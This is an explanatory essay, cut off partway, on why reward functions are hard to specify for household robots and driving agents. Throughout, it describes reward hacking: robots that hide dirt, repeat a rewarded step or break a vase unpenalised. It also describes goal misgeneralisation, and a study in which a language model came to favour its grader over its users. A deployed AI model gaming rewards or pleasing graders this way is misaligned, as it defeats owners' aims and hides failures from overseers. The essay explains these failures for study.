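# Why it is hard to specify rewards for general-purpose agents doing open-ended human tasks

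## Reward functions and open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Somebody has to decide what earns a high number. In a game, the rules mostly settle that. Housework and many other tasks people ask of one another have no such rules, so whoever builds the agent has to invent a way to score them. This is harder when the agent is general-purpose, meaning that people expect it to do many different tasks, including ones its designers never listed.

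Suppose a robot's owner asks it to tidy the kitchen while they go out for an hour. The sink is full of dirty dishes, a vase stands on the counter beside a pile of letters, and an open carton of milk may have gone off. When the owner returns, they will see fairly quickly whether the robot did the job well.

### States, policies and returns

Murphy (2025) sets out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time. The state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as where each plate is, whether the tap is running, and how the robot's arm is bent. An action is anything the agent can do in one step, such as closing its gripper. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training means changing that rule. A trajectory is one whole run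 of states and actions, here from the owner's request to the moment the robot stops.

The agent often cannot see the full state. The robot's camera shows the carton, but not whether the milk inside is sour. The agent then has to work from partial observations, which Murphy treats as the general case.

The reward function is a rule that gives the agent one number for each step. Murphy writes it R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

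G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave its charger and bring a parcel to a door in three steps. The first two steps drain the battery and score −1 each, and the third delivers the parcel and scores +10. Staying on the charger scores 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from the trip is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, so the trip is worth making. With γ = 0.2, the return is −1 − 0.2 + 0.04 × 10 = −0.8, so the best policy is to stay on the charger for ever. Changing the discount makes the robot useless even though the rewards are the same, and Murphy accordingly leaves the choice of discount to the designer, along with the reward function.

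Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Without a discount, the reward is worth the same however long the agent takes, so a step away from the goal can score as well as a step towards it, as long as the agent still gets there.

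The same policy can produce different trajectories with different returns because of chance. A wet plate, for example, may slip on one occasion and not on another. The agent therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible trajectories, weighted by their probability.

### What the designer wants and what the agent gets

A high return does not guarantee a good result, because the reward function can differ from the task metric. The reward function is the rule that produces the agent's rewards. The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about, whether or not anyone has written it down.

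Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat a performance metric as a function that scores every policy and so ranks the policies from worst to best. Different metrics usually produce different rankings. A flawless learning algorithm will find the policy its metric ranks highest, so its results can be no better than the metric. Knox and colleagues observe that the right reward function is "rarely clear" in practice, though treatments of reinforcement learning often assume it has already been supplied. They count four paragraphs in the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on designing a reward when no performance metric is known.

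The obvious way to keep the reward consistent with the task metric is to use the metric itself as the reward. For many tasks, that means 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues give this example of a true task metric in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In chess, the agent would get 1 for winning and 0 for any other move or result. Such a reward is called sparse because it is zero at almost every step.

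Sparse rewards measure success accurately but are hard to learn from. An untrained agent acts almost at random, and a robot arm moving at random will not load a dishwasher. Thousands of attempts can all receive a reward of 0, so the agent cannot distinguish the nearly successful ones from the hopeless ones.

Designers therefore often switch to a dense reward, which gives the agent informative feedback at many steps of the task. The arm might earn a little reward for every centimetre its gripper moves towards a plate, and a little more for closing on it. This speeds up learning, but the reward is no longer the same as the task metric, because it also counts intermediate steps that nobody wants for their own sake.

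Experts usually design the dense version by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how they search by trial and error for a reward function that improves performance on the task metric and also lets the algorithm learn faster. This procedure has its own dangers, and even at its best it requires a task metric that the experts can compute. Without one, they cannot tell whether the latest version of the reward was an improvement.

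### Tasks that come without a score

A chess program can always compute its task metric, because the rules define checkmate and a few lines of code can test for it. Many problems in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has made substantial progress on tasks with reliable verifiers, such as reference answers or automated tests that show whether the output is correct.

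An open-ended task is one where a person can judge success but nobody has a complete written test for it. According to the same paper, success tends to be ambiguous and to have several dimensions. Quite different results may all be acceptable, and a result may satisfy one part of a request while missing another. *Creative Agents* (2023), a paper on building in the video game Minecraft, goes further and states that open-ended tasks have neither fixed targets nor optimal solutions. Its formal model of such a task replaces the reward function in the usual reinforcement learning model with an instruction in ordinary language.

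"Tidy the kitchen" is a good example of an open-ended task. Letters might count as tidy in a neat stack on the counter or in a drawer. A robot that washes every dish but leaves the letters where they were has done part of the job, and it is hard to say how much. The owner could look at any of these kitchens and give an opinion, but has no list of conditions that determines it, and a designer who tries to write one will leave things out.

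Even if the list existed, measuring a robot's success in the physical world could still be difficult. In a simulator or a video game, the software holds the complete state, so it can look up whether the task is finished. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that in the real world, working out how well a robot completed a task can be a challenging perception problem of its own. The paper lists adding sensors to the surroundings to supply reward information as one remedy. For instance, a sensor in the plate rack could count plates.

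A chemical sensor could detect that the milk in the carton is slightly sour, but no instrument in the kitchen measures whether the owner would want it poured away or kept for pancakes.

### One machine, one reward; many homes, many requests

Specifying success is manageable when a machine has one job in one place. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a humanoid robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, that spent about 1,250 hours in 2025 picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 components. Because success meant much the same thing every time, an engineer could write one test to score the work, see where it gave wrong scores over the first few hundred parts, and correct it.

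Specifying a reward is much harder for driving, even though driving is a single task. Knox and colleagues list what a self-driving car's reward might have to cover, including progress towards the destination, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them into a single number. Whose interests count also varies by manufacturer and region, so the same car may need a different reward in a different place. Knox and colleagues suggest that ideal design might require numerous reward functions, or one very large function that takes the context as an input.

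The problem is even harder for a household robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from a robotics company, names generalisation as the biggest challenge in the field and gives the example of cleaning, since every home has different objects in different places. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from a company that builds humanoid robots, similarly contrasts structured commercial work with a living room, which changes constantly. Suppose an engineer spent a month tuning a reward for one owner's kitchen, with its plates in the left-hand cupboard and its vase on the counter. That reward would be wrong for the kitchen next door, and it wouldn't help when the same owner asked the robot to pack a suitcase.

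The experts' trial and error cannot solve this problem either. It takes repeated training runs, with someone knowledgeable inspecting the results of each, and there is no time for that when the owner asks for a tidy kitchen on the way out and wants it done in an hour.

A designer would instead need a reward that works for requests nobody has made yet. *OMNI* (2023), a project that trained agents in a simulated kitchen on tasks proposed by a language model, calls this a "universal reward function", one that can evaluate, for any task, whether the agent has completed it. Such a function would have to contain, in some form, what people mean by tidying, packing, cooking and everything else they might ask for.

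Generality also helps, because an agent that has worked in a thousand kitchens can apply much of what it learned about plates, cupboards and even owners to the next one. Most owners, for example, want their dishes clean. An engineer building a new single-purpose machine can reuse much less. Specifying the reward is still hard where owners differ or a request is new, because the reward function then has to be right in homes where nobody has checked it.

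### What stands between robots and the kitchen

Home robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have succeeded, but they are very narrow, and a robot butler remains far away. In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) reviews the dominant ideas about how robots might learn many tasks and generalise to new situations. He reaches a conclusion he calls counter-intuitive, that the primary challenge is how people transfer their knowledge to robots, rather than the learning algorithms or the hardware. A reward function is one way to transfer that knowledge, but it seems a very limited one. To teach a robot to tidy a kitchen, the owner would have to convey everything they know about a tidy room through one number per step.

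Chelsea Finn, a roboticist at Stanford, described the same gap in an interview, Imbue's *Chelsea Finn, Stanford* (2022). In earlier laboratory experiments, she said, the researchers gave the robot a reward function, shaped so that it got credit for coming a little closer to the goal. Robots don't get this feedback outside the laboratory, because "the real world doesn't tell you how well you're doing". Finn also often had to reset the scene by hand after each attempt, and the skill the robot learned was specific to the objects and scene it trained on.

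Agrawal's ranking of the obstacles is open to dispute, however, because even a perfect reward function would not by itself make a robot dexterous. In the same interview, Finn called low-level motor control "a huge bottleneck". Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that even picking objects off the floor is still a challenge for robots.

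By early December 2026, humanoid robots were cleaning some homes, with people closely involved. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a service in which a remote person operates each robot and decides when to let it do a task alone. Salvador reports that Figure's robots finished the whole task in 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, gives the rates for two of the chores, 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys.

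Figure tested a version of its system that had not trained on the company's large dataset of human behaviour. With the same task-specific data and other training conditions, this version completed only 9% of trials. The human data therefore made a very large difference, much as Agrawal would predict. But recordings of people at work show both how to move and what to aim for, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Tau's arrangement is easier to interpret because a remote operator watches the room and judges when the robot needs help, which is the feedback that Finn said the real world does not provide.

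## What a written reward leaves out

Suppose an engineer writes a reward for this one kitchen anyway, ignoring the kitchen next door. The sink holds eight dirty dishes, a camera records the room, the robot takes one action a minute, and the owner will be back in an hour. Even this much smaller job goes wrong, in a way that depends on what the engineer writes down.

### Three rewards for one kitchen

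The simplest reward is a penalty of 1 per minute for every dirty dish the camera can see. If the sink holds eight dishes and each takes two minutes to wash, the robot loses 8 points in each of the first two minutes, 7 in each of the next two, and so on, for a total of 72. If it lays a towel over the sink instead, which takes one minute, it loses only 8. Under this reward, covering the dishes is the better policy, and a better learning algorithm will find it more reliably.

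Here the engineer measured the wrong thing, counting only the dirty dishes in view instead of all of them. Amodei and colleagues (2016) foresaw this failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential list of research problems that uses a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque.

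*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the towel example. A simulated robot moves around a floor of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants, is the number of squares where a cheap sensor detects no dirt, up to 24. The true reward is the number of pieces of dirt delivered to the bin, and the robot never receives it during training.

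After 500 practice episodes, the robot's final policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. It used the rug twice and delivered nothing. Osei then trained a second robot with a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt on board. This robot never used the rug and delivered two of the four pieces, but it also scored 23 on the proxy, so anyone looking only at the sensor would have rated the two robots equal.

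The second robot did improve, but the penalty may not be the only cause. The robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from recorded demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. All of these results come from a single floor plan. Designing the penalty also required knowing the tricks in advance. Osei proves that in this small world the proxy overstates the true reward by exactly the amount of the penalised behaviour. The proof relies on a complete list of where a piece of dirt can end up (covered, delivered or abandoned in the robot's hold), and nobody has such a list for a real kitchen.

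The engineer might give up on the camera and award one point for each dish the robot loads into the dishwasher, as counted by a switch in the rack that never makes an error. Suppose loading or unloading a dish takes a minute. A robot that loads all eight dishes and leaves them there earns 8 points in eight minutes and can earn no more. A robot that spends the remaining 52 minutes of the hour repeatedly taking one dish out and putting it back earns another 26 points, for a total of 34.

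All 34 dishes went into the dishwasher, so the measurement is accurate. But the engineer rewarded a step towards the result instead of the result, and the robot can repeat that step to collect more reward. A penalty for unloading would cancel the extra reward from this particular loop. A later section covers how to add such intermediate rewards safely.

The engineer's last attempt describes the finished kitchen and leaves the method to the robot:

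every dish is clean, and every dish is in the cupboard, and the counter is clear

The robot receives 1 when the whole statement is true and 0 until then, with the usual discount. Suppose the sensors are also perfect, so that neither hiding the dishes nor reloading them works any longer. The robot washes and stores all eight, then clears the counter with one sweep of its arm. This knocks the letters into the bin with the milk carton and the vase onto the floor, where it breaks. The robot still receives 1, because the statement is true.

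The written reward omits the vase and the letters, which the owner cared about. Better sensors can fix a wrong measurement, and an engineer who notices that the reward is for a step can reward the result instead. An omission is harder to fix because nothing in the written reward shows what is missing.

### Why silence about the vase is not neutral

A reward with no term for the vase gives the robot no reason to keep it intact. The robot compares trajectories only by their returns, and two trajectories that differ only in whether the vase survives have the same return.

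In practice the two trajectories will rarely have equal returns, because being careful takes time. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that must carry a box across a room where a vase stands in the way. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment in effect expresses indifference to all the others. With the previous section's discount of 0.99, if the robot breaks the vase and finishes in 15 steps, instead of walking around it and finishing in 17, its return rises by about 0.02, and the reward includes no penalty for the broken vase to offset this gain.

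*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for each dish it serves, discounted over time so that it works quickly. The robot might track dirt onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine, or split one dish into several small ones to raise the count. In a power cut, it would keep trying to serve. Shah and Krasheninnikov say designers keep making this mistake because people forget to specify what should stay as it is. There are too many such things to list, and these preferences are usually satisfied without anyone asking.

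Giving a robot a better understanding of its surroundings does not solve this problem. In another of their examples, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot can predict that the vase will break, but its reward does not penalize breaking it.

They propose inferring what Alice wants from the current state of the room. Alice has lived there for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she has been avoiding it. Shah and Krasheninnikov turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that the room's present state results from a person acting for some time on an unknown reward, and that the person usually chose good actions for that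 reward. It then searches for the reward that makes the present state most probable, taking into account all the histories that could have led to it.

States that take effort to maintain count most in this calculation. Few rewards would lead a person to keep a vase intact in a busy room, so seeing an intact one narrows the possible rewards a lot. A vase gathers dust whatever its owner wants, so the dust reveals very little. In the owner's kitchen, an agent reasoning this way would protect the vase on the counter but conclude little from the dirty dishes, which pile up by themselves.

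The letters are harder to interpret, because the pile would look the same whether someone meant to deal with them tonight or just wanted them out of the way. The method also has trouble with a vase in a corner where Alice rarely walks, since it would have survived there even if she didn't care about it. And a messy room gives the robot no reason to clean, so the inferred reward can conflict with a request to clean it. Shah and Krasheninnikov added the inferred reward to the specified one, using a weight to balance them, and said that ideally the robot would ask for clarification. They tested the method in small grid worlds where the robot already knew the effect of every action. The argument seems right, and it shows that much of the missing information is in the room, but extracting that information from a real room is much harder than from a grid world.

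### Penalties for changing things

A more direct remedy is to penalise side effects, meaning changes that the reward function does not cover. The engineer can't list everything that should stay the same, but can perhaps tell the robot to change as little as possible. An impact measure typically compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and subtracts a penalty for the difference.

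Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a tidy kitchen, loses 0.2 points to discounting if it takes the long way round the vase, and loses 0.5 points for each object that ends up different from how it would otherwise have been. Washing and storing the eight dishes changes eight objects, so the robot loses 4 points but still gains 6 overall, before discounting. Breaking the vase would save 0.2 points and lose 0.5, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to go around the vase without deterring it from tidying.

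Now suppose the owner held a party last night, and there are sixty dishes. At 0.5 each, the penalty for washing them is 30 points, so the robot's best policy is to stand still. The engineer can lower the penalty, but no value will work, because the robot will start washing only if the penalty is below 10/60, or about 0.17 per object, and will spare the vase only if the penalty is above 0.2. A washed plate and a broken vase each count as one changed object, and a chore consists largely of changing things.

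In Shah and Krasheninnikov's version of this objection, a robot with an impact penalty might go out to buy a cup of coffee, because making one at home would affect the water and the coffee maker. They also note that a penalty could prevent several of the waiter's accidents but would not stop it from serving empty plates. People want to prevent only the bad changes. Penalizing changes to vases more than changes to plates would help, but then someone has to write down how much each thing in the house matters, and anything missing from that list goes unprotected.

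### Goal conditions for a thousand chores

The BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark gives a good reason to be less pessimistic. It has a written goal for each of 1,000 everyday household activities, from canning food to "tidying bedroom", set in simulated, fully furnished buildings. The annual BEHAVIOR Challenge uses part of the collection, and its organisers say the 2026 edition covered 100 full-length tasks in seven simulated homes.

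Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, explain the format. Each activity has a file in a special language, the Behavior Domain Definition Language. The file lists the objects involved, their initial states and a set of goal conditions called predicates. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false, and it concerns either the state of one object, such as a closed fridge, or a relation between objects, such as a jar inside a cabinet. For a task about rearranging a kitchen, the goal amounts to this:

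appliance 1 is in the cabinet, and appliance 2 is in the cabinet, and the mixer is in the cabinet, and the cabinet is closed

The robot succeeds if all four conditions are true at the end. Otherwise it gets partial credit, called the Q-score, equal to the fraction that are true. A robot that puts everything away but leaves the cabinet open scores 0.75. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the score uses the best-matched goal clause, so a goal can allow more than one acceptable arrangement.

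Conditions like these avoid two of the kitchen's three faults. They describe the result, so moving the mixer in and out of the cabinet earns nothing extra. They also refer to the state of the simulated world rather than a camera image, so a towel would not help. They don't depend on where the objects start, and the competition uses the same conditions for many starting arrangements. Hand-tuning a reward for each kitchen would not have produced a thousand usable goals.

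Robots have also become much better at meeting them. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, The North Star, reached a Q-score of 0.683 and fully completed 48.2% of its attempts. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 and completed 12.4%. The two results are not directly comparable because the 2025 competition had only 50 tasks. But He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, also tested their system on those 50 tasks. It scored 0.588, against 0.261 for the 2025 winner on the public test arrangements, even though the 2026 rules allowed less time.

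A written list of true-or-false goal conditions can help an agent learn as well as grade it. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks that their trained policy did badly. Before the test, the model practised each task in the simulator, where it could save a scene, try one part of the job, check which conditions held and try again. It also had recordings of people doing the task. It then wrote notes for its later attempts. It averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the trained policy. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the team chose tasks where it had done better in trials or where the policy scored about zero.

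But the conditions leave out everything that happens along the way. Rasouli and colleagues point out that the Q-score depends only on the final states of the target objects, so a robot can drop the mixer, pick it up, put it in the cabinet and receive full credit. Objects that are not targets don't count, so a robot that knocks the chopping board to the floor while slicing vegetables loses no points.

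They rescored the top two entries from 2025 on 20 tasks, withdrawing credit when a robot had dropped or mishandled a target object or had left something like a kettle on its side. In the kitchen example above, with the mixer dropped and the cabinet open, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. On average, the winner's score fell from 0.256 to 0.239 (about 7%), and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173 (about 10%). These reductions are small, but they probably understate the problem, because both robots failed most of the time and rescoring can only withdraw credit that a robot has earned. The winner committed an average of 0.53 violations involving target objects, but many occurred where it had already lost the points.

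Other tests have found the same gap. *SafeManip* (2026) checked runs in RoboCasa365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks, and found that 29% to 42% of runs broke at least one safety rule, depending on the policy, and that some of these runs counted as successes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested a real robot arm on putting household items in a box. In 4 of the 26 successful runs, the item slipped or fell before the planned release but still landed in the box, which would matter for a fragile item such as a wine glass.

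Even in a simulator, someone has to write the code that decides which states count as success, and that code can be wrong. *SafeCasa* (2026), a safety dataset built on the same simulated kitchens, reports cases where the simulator's success check did not match what reviewers saw the robot do.

Rasouli and colleagues propose extra conditions to close the gap. Under their stricter score, support objects such as the chopping board must not fall or end up more than 10 centimetres from where they started. The score also requires careful handling of electrical devices, fragile objects, full containers and cooked food. These conditions would catch many accidents, but they are another written list. The list is workable because it covers only objects already in the task description, but that means it would not protect a vase unrelated to the task.

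The format also cannot express a matter of opinion. For the benchmark's "Tidying bedroom" task, someone decided which objects belonged where, but a different owner may want the books by the bed. The format handles degrees of success poorly too. Larchenko and colleagues found that the task of attaching a camera to a tripod gives no credit for a camera that is almost attached. That is reasonable for a camera, but it suits tidying a kitchen less well, because a kitchen can be more or less tidy.

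So BEHAVIOR-1K shows that people can write good task metrics for many chores. It is weaker evidence that these metrics would make safe rewards, because the leading robots did not learn mainly by maximising them. The system built by He and colleagues was trained on 20,000 demonstrations by people operating the simulated robot. Those people presumably knew a lot about how to treat a kitchen, and Rasouli and colleagues report that violations are rare in the demonstrations, though common when the trained robots act on their own. The demonstrations therefore give the robot some information that the goal conditions omit, which an agent that learned only by trying to make the conditions true would not get.

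### Optimising part of what a person values

A broken vase is a limited loss. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about how much a person can lose in general when a reward covers only some of what they care about.

In this model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the world cannot have unlimited amounts of all of them. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The robot's reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it increases whenever one of those J increases. The robot then increases the reward as far as the world allows, or indefinitely if there is no maximum.

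They first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could still lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher. This alone does not prove that the person is worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses.

The main theorem shows that, for any level of overall value, however bad, if an attribute missing from the reward can fall low enough, optimising the reward eventually brings the person down to that level or below. This holds for every choice of rewarded attributes and every method of optimisation, as long as the possible states at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Loosely, compactness here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. It usually follows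 from diminishing returns, where each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or is harder to achieve, than the one before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. The shared budget is that the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100, so each further point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the system starts with plenty of the two unmeasured attributes, and that none of the four can fall below zero:

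| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Overall value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but overall value rises only at first, from 16 to 20, and then falls to 14.1, below where it started. A designer who checked the results early would have concluded that the reward was working well.

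The loss stops at 14.1 here because the attribute cannot fall below zero. The theorem's much stronger conclusion needs an attribute that can become very bad. In a kitchen, the harm from an omission therefore depends heavily on what the engineer forgot. Leaving a vase out of the reward risks at most a broken vase, while leaving out the gas hob risks the loss of the house.

The theorem fails when attributes trade off at a constant rate. Suppose a person values two things, overall value is their sum, and the budget allows a total of 10. A robot rewarded only for the first can move everything from the second to the first, and overall value stays at 10. The states worth at least 10 extend without limit in one direction, so they do not form a compact set. Real preferences are seldom like this, since few people would trade their last plate for a thousandth spoon.

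Two other assumptions matter more for household robots. The first is that the reward always increases with more of an attribute. This is true of the count of dishes loaded, but not of the goal conditions in BEHAVIOR-1K, because the reward cannot increase once they are all met. A robot with such a goal may still break the vase while meeting the conditions, but it then has no reason to keep sacrificing other things in the house for more clean dishes. The second assumption is that all the attributes compete, whereas leaving the letters where they are does not stop the robot from loading the dishes. The theorem is best read as a warning about open-ended rewards and powerful optimisers, and is less useful for predicting what happens in an hour of tidying.

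Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a real gain for the person. Impact penalties aim for this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to achieve for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for the person to keep checking and change the reward along the way. In the table, someone who checked partway through could have stopped the system at 20. This works only if the robot changes things no faster than the person can react, and an owner who is out for an hour cannot react during that time. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

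### Reward hacking and wrongly learned goals

Economists and social scientists knew this pattern long before robots could do household tasks. Goodhart's law, as popularly worded, says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes research on the law as the study of how optimising a proxy can diverge from the intended goal. Amodei and colleagues apply the law to their cleaning robot. The amount of bleach a cleaner uses may be a fair guide to how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can simply pour it down the drain.

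In reinforcement learning, reward hacking usually means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines it formally for a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the agent's expected return on the proxy while lowering its expected return on the true reward. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable.

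Osei measured such a pair. Before any training, she programmed two cleaning policies by hand and ran them on 20 random floor plans. The one that cleaned as intended averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward, while the one that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 and 0. Switching from the first policy to the second is reward hacking, because the proxy rises while the true reward falls. By the same definition, a robot that goes from walking around the vase to walking through it is also hacking its reward, so the definition covers omissions from the reward as well as bad sensors.

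Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. An agent can blend policies in any proportion, so if the two rewards disagree about even one trade-off, some change in the blend will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent has only a limited number of policies to choose from. Even when a proxy is hackable, whether an agent exploits it depends on what the agent finds during training.

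A robot can also behave badly when its reward is right. Suppose the engineer has a perfect reward and trains the robot in a hundred kitchens where the letters always belong in the drawer to the left of the sink. The robot may learn to put letters wherever their owner keeps them, or it may learn to put paper in the left-hand drawer. Both policies earn full reward in training. But in the next kitchen, the owner keeps recycling in the left-hand drawer, and a robot following the second policy throws the letters away. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

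The two failures can look identical to the owner, who finds the letters in the recycling either way. Computing the reward for what the robot did tells them apart. A high score means the reward was wrong and the robot hacked it, while a low score means the reward was right but the robot learned the wrong goal from it. The robot with the drawer needs more varied kitchens to train in, and rewriting its reward wouldn't help. The robot with the towel needs a different reward, because what it does with the towel scores well in every kitchen. Shah and Krasheninnikov make a similar distinction when they say that their waiter's bad behaviour has nothing to do with unfamiliar situations, since its reward would encourage the same behaviour even in a perfectly robust robot.

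A third possibility, between these two, is that an agent learns to seek the approval of whatever is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this in OpenAI's language model o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

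This result comes from one training run of one language model, and nobody has shown the same in a household robot. But if the tendency is general, omissions in a written reward do more harm. A robot that had learned to care for kitchens might spare the vase even though its reward omitted it, but a robot that had learned to satisfy its grader would have no reason to. Longer training would also make that second robot less likely to spare the vase by accident.

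## Weights, hints and designers' mistakes

Suppose the engineer has listed everything the owner cares about, including the vase and the letters, and has a reliable sensor for each item. The robot's reward must still be a single number at each step, so the engineer must decide how much each item counts. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results.

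Only the ratios between the weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. If the engineer adds 1 to the reward at every step, a slow run collects more of these extra points than a quick one, so the robot can increase its return by working slowly.

### How much risk a penalty allows

Suppose a robot scores 10 for leaving the kitchen clean, −50 if something breaks, and 0 for doing nothing. The owner would rank these outcomes in the same order. But the robot can't choose between them directly. Cleaning carries some risk of breaking something, and the three scores determine how much risk is worth taking.

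Let p be the probability that a cleaning run goes well, so that 1 − p is the probability of a breakage. Cleaning and idling have the same expected return when

0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

This gives 60p = 50, so p = 5/6. Cleaning and idling therefore earn the same expected reward when 1 run in 6 ends in a breakage, and a robot that breaks things less often than that does better by cleaning. For example, a robot that cleaned every day and broke something once a week would score higher than one that stayed idle.

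Most owners would want a much more careful robot. Suppose this one would accept a breakage in 1 run in 1,000 and no more. If the penalty is X, the two returns are equal when 0 = 0.999 × 10 − 0.001X, so X = 9.99/0.001 = 9,990. In general, if the owner accepts a breakage with probability q, the penalty has to be 10(1 − q)/q:

| Highest acceptable risk of breakage | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 run in 6 | 50 |
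| 1 run in 10 | 90 |
| 1 run in 100 | 990 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 9,990 |

An engineer choosing numbers by feel would probably not set the penalty at 9,990, because 50 already looks severe next to a reward of 10. The calculation also assumes that the owner would be exactly indifferent at some level of risk, which is one of the axioms in the next section.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a driving example with rewards of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. If one trip in ten ends in a crash, driving has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, although most people would rather leave such a car parked.

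Training software can shrink even a well-chosen penalty. Knox warns about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, and gives the example of a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision gives only −1, and driving earns a positive reward on average as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips.

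### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues ran this kind of check on 19 published papers about reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in depth, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the return of a whole drive from the reward function.

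Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

This happens because rewards for progress add up. In a simple case from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing, so a drive that ends in a crash scores 3 and staying parked scores 0. The slides also show a published reward function from 2019, one of the seven that favoured the crash. It awards up to 1 point per step for speed, with the maximum at 80 km/h, and deducts 10 points for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h are enough to offset a crash.

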